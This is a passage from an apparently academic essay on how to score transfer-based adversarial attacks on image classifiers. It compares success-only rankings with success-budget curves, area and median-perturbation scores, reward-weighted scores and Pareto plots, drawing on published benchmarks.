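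The transfer rate also depended on the target model and hardly at all on the surrogate. Images made on any of the other convolutional networks fooled ResNet-50 between 72.0% and 73.5% of the time and Inception v3 between 81.2% and 82.4%. These results are consistent with each target mainly making its own usual mistakes.

White-box success on the convolutional networks was about 93% to 94%, well above the black-box rate. The ensemble attack reached 92.3% in the black-box results, but it was not truly black-box, because it combined the gradients of all the surrogates in a family and those same models served as targets.

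Even if the models were accurate, the correlation would be limited because it combines results from all five limits. A limit of 32 allows a perturbation 16 times as large as a limit of 2, so most of the variation in L2 norm comes from the limit rather than from differences between attacks under the same limit. The correlation also combines white-box and black-box results from very different collections. For example, average black-box success on the convolutional networks was 52.8% on chest X-rays and 95.4% on skin pictures. Differences this large can hide an effect of perturbation size within any one collection.

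Running the unaltered images through the same models would show how much of the flat result comes from ordinary errors. Researchers would then need to calculate the correlation separately for each limit, collection and pair of models to learn whether L2 size matters under a shared limit. Until someone does this, the study gives no reason to reject or qualify the rankings from ImageNet. Its own black-box results hardly rank the attacks, since the six that used a single surrogate differ by less than 1 point.

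## Scores that count perturbation size

Suppose attack X fools a target model on 20%, 45% and 60% of images at perturbation limits of 4, 8 and 16, and attack Y fools it on 30%, 48% and 55%. A paper that tested only at 16 would rank X first by 5 points, but Y leads by 10 points at 4 and has the higher average over the three limits, 44.3% to 41.7%. Several proposed scores take perturbation size into account, and they don't all rank the same attack first in this example.

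### Success at every budget

The simplest remedy is to plot success at many limits, as Biggio and Roli recommend. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used such curves to compare 15 attacks and 16 models, most of them defended. For an untargeted attack, the height of the curve at budget ε is

$$s(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

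where $x'_i$ is the image altered under that budget, $M$ is the number of images the model classifies correctly before the attack, and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. If $C$ is the target model, this is the unfiltered target error rate on its clean-correct images.

To draw a curve for a fixed-budget attack, the researchers searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded on each image, then counted how many images needed no more than ε. The curve can never fall as ε grows, because an image that counts as a success at a budget of 4 also counts at 16. But a real attack can succeed on fewer images when its budget is increased, as FGSM does on its surrogate at large budgets.

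If straight lines connect the results, the curves for X and Y cross at a limit of 11. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* contains a real crossing between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES and PGD-AT. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a limit of about 13 on the 255 scale but less accurate at about 38.

Rankings of transfer attacks seem to be more stable. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark with 30 transfer attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that the success rates of most attacks rose roughly in parallel as the perturbation budget grew. For those attacks, a ranking at a budget of 16 would probably hold at 8. But four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) were well ahead at large budgets, and their success rates dropped more than the others' at small ones.

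The likely reason is that these four try to change what the picture appears to show. In one of the benchmark's examples, an attack called LGV made the target classifier label a photograph of a dam as a groyne, a low barrier built out from a shore, with a budget of about 2.5. The four exceptions failed at that budget. As the budget grew, the classifier labelled IAA's version of the photograph a jellyfish and finally a bubble, but only once the bubble-like pattern was plain to see.

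In the AB-FGSM paper's test of perturbation limits from 0 to 40, the curves for MI-FGSM and AB-FGSM cross at about 17, so AB-FGSM's lead at 16 in the main table is less secure than it looks. AI-FGSM was on average 6 points below MI-FGSM, and I-FGSM was last. NI-FGSM's curve rose until the limit reached about 15 and then levelled off. The paper infers that NI-FGSM is poor at finding a useful direction, but its perturbations may have stopped growing even though the limit allowed larger ones. Reporting their size would have settled the question.

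A curve adds little when success hardly changes with the budget, as in the medical imaging study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate*.

### Turning the curve into one number

Curves are hard to rank, so some benchmarks reduce each one to an area. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares white-box attacks, plots the model's accuracy on altered images, $1 - s(\epsilon)$, and measures the area under the curve. A strong attack lowers accuracy at small budgets, so the area is small. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents this area as a better measure than the success rate at one fixed perturbation size.

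For images the model classifies correctly before the attack, the area has a plain meaning. Let $d_i$ be the smallest budget that works on image $i$. The image adds to the accuracy curve at every budget below $d_i$ and nowhere else, so

$$\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \big(1 - s(\epsilon)\big)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \min(d_i, \epsilon_{\max})$$

The area is the average of the smallest budgets that work, with any image that survives the whole range counted at the maximum.

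The choice of range can decide which attack scores higher. With straight lines joining the results and no successes at a limit of zero, X averages 36.9% and Y 39.3% over limits from 0 to 16. Over limits from 8 to 16, X averages 52.5% and Y 51.5%. Someone who thinks limits below 8 are too strict to matter for transfer would pick X, but the area can't be used to check whether that opinion is right.

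*AttackBench* combines the best results from all the attacks in the benchmark into a hypothetical best attack, then measures the gap between its curve and each real attack's curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adopts this idea under the name Attack Optimality Index and notes that the scores depend on which attacks are in the pool. Adding a much stronger attack lowers the score of every older one. That is acceptable in a maintained benchmark, but scores from papers with different pools aren't comparable.

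### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, held with the NeurIPS conference, scored attacks by size instead of success. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, set out the rules. Each attack tried to fool the five best models in the contest with the smallest L2 perturbation it could find, and its score was the median:

$$\text{attack score} = \operatorname{median}\big\{\|x'_{i,m} - x_i\|_2 \;:\; \text{all images } i,\ \text{top-five models } m\big\}$$

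Lower scores were better. When an attack failed, the organisers replaced its output with a uniform grey image, which penalised failures heavily. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-place entry in the targeted contest, gives the number of images as 200, so each score was the median of 1,000 distances.

Unlike in the 2017 competition, an attack could query the model with up to 1,000 images for each photograph and receive the label for each one. Brendel and colleagues wanted attacks that adapted to each model, because they considered generic transferred images much easier to defend against. Searching for the smallest perturbation makes sense when an attack can query the model, because it can keep shrinking the change and checking that it still works. A transfer attacker who can't query the target can't tell how far the change can shrink before the attack fails.

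Researchers can still calculate the score for transfer attacks by testing each image on the target at increasingly large perturbation limits. But the result describes an attacker who knew in advance the smallest limit that would fool the target for each image.

Brendel and colleagues chose the median so that a few extreme distances wouldn't dominate the score, but the median can also hide many failures. Suppose attack P fools a model on six images out of ten with perturbations of L2 norm 1 and fails on the other four, while attack Q fools it on all ten with a norm of 1.2. P scores better because its median is 1 and Q's is 1.2.

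If an attack fails on more than half the images, its score is the distance from one of the photographs to a grey square, which depends very little on the attack's own perturbations. Many transfer attacks fail this often at a perturbation limit of 16, including I-FGSM when transferred between Inception v3 and Inception v4.

X needs a perturbation limit of about 10.7 to fool the model on half the images, and Y needs about 10.3, so Y scores slightly better. If the threshold were 55% of images, X would score better, with a limit of 13.3 compared with 16 for Y.

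*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives both kinds of score for the same CIFAR-10 transfer attacks. The surrogate was TRADES, and one target was ADP, a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. These are the results, with sizes converted to the 255 scale:

| Attack | Median smallest perturbation | Target's accuracy at a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.8 | 73.4% |
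| I-FGSM | 12.2 | 71.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 12.8 | 70.4% |
| DI with momentum | 13.0 | 73.4% |

FGSM and DI tie at a limit of 8, although FGSM typically needs a perturbation nearly 4 steps larger to succeed. A test at 8 alone would not have shown this gap. I-FGSM needs smaller perturbations than MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM does more damage at 8. Both differences between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are small and could easily reverse on another target, while the gap between FGSM and DI is harder to dismiss.

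### Between a query attack and a white-box attack

A perturbation size means little unless we know how hard the target is to fool. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon therefore place each transfer attack on a scale from a white-box attack on the target to a black-box attack that has no surrogate and uses only the labels the target returns.

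They take from the surrogate only the direction of the perturbation. They then move the image along that direction until the target changes its label, and record the RMS change at that point. Let $\bar d_{\text{transfer}}$, $\bar d_{\text{white}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{query}}$ be the average changes the three attacks need. The score works out to

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{white}}}$$

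Suppose the query attack needs an average perturbation size of 10 and the white-box attack needs 2. If a transfer attack needs 4, its score is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. If it needs 12, its score is −0.25, which means the attacker would have done better without a surrogate.

Maho and colleagues argue that ranking surrogates by success rate alone can favor the wrong one. A surrogate that is hard to fool forces the attack to make large perturbations, and perturbations that large will fool almost any weaker target, whatever their direction. This objection applies mainly to attacks that stop once they have fooled the surrogate, and it is weaker when every attack uses the full perturbation allowed by the same limit.

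The experiments covered 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that all the models classified correctly, and excluded surrogates with the same design as the target. The query attacks could make 2,000 queries per image. With a randomly chosen surrogate, DI averaged −0.16. With the best surrogate for each image, it reached 0.52, about halfway between the two reference attacks, while I-FGSM reached 0.29. Choosing the surrogate by success rate gave DI −0.21, slightly worse than choosing at random. The score rose to 0.40 with a selection method that sent 200 ordinary photographs to the target to see which surrogate behaved most like it, and also tried the altered images on the other available models.

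The negative scores are a useful corrective to the idea that adversarial images transfer easily. But they come from comparing a transfer attack with an attack that made up to 2,000 queries per image, and many transfer attackers can't make any. The transfer attack also gets the help of a few queries to find the exact point where the target changes its label. Maho and colleagues say that their definition shows transfer at its best. An attacker with no access to the target could neither run the query attack nor find that point.

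The scale also shifts when its reference attacks improve, so a better query attack would lower every transfer attack's score. The perturbation at the white-box end can also be extremely small. To fool one target on half the images, the white-box attack needed an RMS change of 0.19, while the query attacks needed 9.7. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers would erase a change of 0.19 spread evenly over an image.

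The reference attacks are fixed for any one target, so the score ranks transfer attacks against that target only by average perturbation size, which is sensitive to the hardest images. If each image in the invented example needs the smallest of the three limits that works, and the images on which an attack fails at 16 would need a limit of $F$ on average, the overall average is $5.2 + 0.40F$ for X and $3.76 + 0.45F$ for Y. Y ranks ahead if $F$ is below 28.8, and X ranks ahead if it is above. The ranking therefore depends on how much larger the perturbations would have to be on images where the attacks failed within the usual limit. In the worst cases that Maho and colleagues illustrate, the required RMS changes were 87.8 and 128.7, which destroyed the images.

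### Multiplying success by a reward

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, give credit for each success according to how little the attack changed the image:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]\, R(\epsilon_i) = \text{success rate} \times \text{average reward}$$

Here $g$ is the target, $N$ the number of images, $\epsilon_i$ the budget used for image $i$, and $R$ a reward that falls as the budget rises. The reward is set to $R(\epsilon) = 1/\epsilon$ and averaged over the successful images only.

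Liu and colleagues' own attack picks a separate perturbation budget for each image without querying the target about that image. It makes the altered image on some of the available models and checks it on others. If the checking models still give the true label too much probability, the attack raises the budget by 4, starting at 4 and stopping at 20. However, Liu and colleagues tuned the cut-off probability on the target itself, so the published results are a little better than an attacker with no access to the target could expect.

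Some of their results, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the target, show why a combined score can be useful. DTMI adds momentum and small shifts of the image to DI:

| Attack | Success rate | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI, one budget for all images | 61.1% | 0.0759 | 4.64% |
| DI, budget chosen per image | 69.4% | 0.0819 | 5.68% |
| DTMI, one budget for all images | 63.9% | 0.1147 | 7.33% |
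| DTMI, budget chosen per image | 69.4% | 0.1358 | 9.42% |

With adaptive budgets, DI and DTMI have the same success rate, so scoring by success alone would rank them equally. Their average rewards correspond to budgets of about 12.2 for DI and 7.4 for DTMI. Most people would presumably prefer DTMI because it needs the smaller change.

The two factors should appear beside the product so that readers can catch errors like one in the same table. For another attack, DTI, the success rate is 57.3% and the average reward is 0.1101, which multiply to 6.31%, but the printed score is 5.68%.

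With a reward of $1/\epsilon$, halving the perturbation raises the score as much as doubling the success rate. If Y had to use one limit for every image, it would score 0.30/4 = 0.075 at a limit of 4 and 0.48/8 = 0.060 at a limit of 8, so the lower limit would score higher even though Y fails on 70% of images there. With the smallest working limit for each image, X scores 0.091 and Y scores 0.102.

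Scores based on different kinds of distance aren't comparable either. Liu and colleagues test attacks that change an image's colours and textures, and these score as high as 31.32%. For those attacks, ε limits the factor by which the image's style features may grow or shrink, with a maximum of 3.5. Dividing by such a small number produces a high score, so the score doesn't show that these attacks are better than the pixel-based ones.

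Human judges can replace the distance formula. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest whose early rounds combined success with automatic measures of image quality. One of these, LPIPS, was there mainly to stop contestants submitting unrelated pictures they had found online. In the final, people compared 5,000 altered images with the originals. An image earned nothing if its meaning had changed, and otherwise the judges rated its quality from 1 to 5:

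$$\text{score} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) \neq y_i\big] \times \text{meaning preserved (0 or 1)} \times \frac{\text{quality}}{5}$$

Liu and colleagues' attack placed first in a competition of 1,559 teams that weighted each successful image by its quality. This rule penalizes attacks that turn every photograph into noise, without using a norm. It still depends on a choice of weights, since one successful image of the highest quality counts as much as five of the lowest.

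### Success and visibility as two axes

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, plot each attack's success rate against a measure of how visible its changes are, instead of combining the two numbers. They run each attack at limits from 2 to 32. One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Unlike a success-budget curve, which plots success against the limit, this plot shows the measured effect on the picture.

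Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all transfer attacks changed images more noticeably than PGD under the same perturbation limit. Dai and colleagues reply that PGD's changes are less noticeable at a limit of 16 because the attack is weak there, with a success rate of about 32%. Stronger attacks reach that rate at much smaller limits, where they do better on the visibility measures than PGD does at 16. An attacker satisfied with PGD's success rate would therefore do better with a stronger attack and a smaller limit. At the limit of 16 that most papers use, however, the stronger attacks' changes are still more visible than PGD's.

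The 32% is an average over seven unseen models and the surrogate, so it can overstate transfer. If PGD fools the surrogate every time, it fools the unseen models only about 22% of the time. A stronger attack with a small budget may fool the surrogate less often, and then two attacks with equal averages would transfer at different rates. Plotting the unseen models alone would avoid this problem.

Dai and colleagues also propose a change to existing attacks that discourages altering many pixel values by the full amount allowed. Applied to MI-FGSM with a limit of 16, it raised average success from 42.9% to 44.2% and lowered LPIPS, which rises with visible difference, from 0.289 to 0.198. The RMS change fell from about 11.5 to 8.6, although the largest single change usually stayed at 16. A score based only on success would reflect the 1.3-point gain but not the larger improvements in LPIPS and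 RMS change.

Comparing two attacks on both success rate and perturbation size doesn't always show that one is better. To fool 45% of images, Y needs a perturbation limit of about 7.3 and X needs 8, but to fool 55%, X needs about 13.3 and Y needs 16. Neither attack dominates the other, at least when the limit is the measure of visibility, so choosing between them requires deciding what success rate is enough.

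The ranking of attacks also depends on which visibility measure is used. At a limit of 16, PGD scores better than OPS on LPIPS (0.155 against 0.293) but worse on NIQE (8.29 against 6.75), which rates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original. Lower is better on both measures. Dai and colleagues use several measures for this reason, and acknowledge that none matches human perception exactly.

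### A reply from the defender of success-only scoring

Someone who scores attacks by success alone can answer that these alternatives replace a simple choice with a less visible one. A combined score has to fix an exchange rate between success and size, and nothing in the data determines it. In the invented example, if each attack uses the smallest of the three limits that works on each image, the reward function decides the winner:

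| Reward for a success at limit ε | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any limit up to 16 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 1 − ε/32 | 0.4375 | 0.4325 |
| 1 − ε/24 | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| 1/ε | 0.091 | 0.102 |

All four are defensible, and a researcher who has just invented X could choose one of the first two without appearing improper. Measuring success at a limit fixed beforehand, as the 2017 competition did, gives researchers less freedom to choose a score that favors their own method.

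Another objection to combining success and perturbation size in one score is that nobody measures perturbation size well. If LPIPS and NIQE rank two attacks differently by how much they damage images, a score that multiplies success by either metric can depend on which one is used, so the single number looks more exact than it is.

Both points are good reasons not to rank attacks by a product alone. They are much weaker objections to a success-budget curve, which has no exchange rate and needs no theory of perception. Measuring success at a single limit also imposes weights, shown in the table's first row, by giving full credit for any perturbation up to 16 and none for one of 17. Reporting success rates at 4, 8 and 16, rather than only at 16, lets readers apply whichever weights they prefer.
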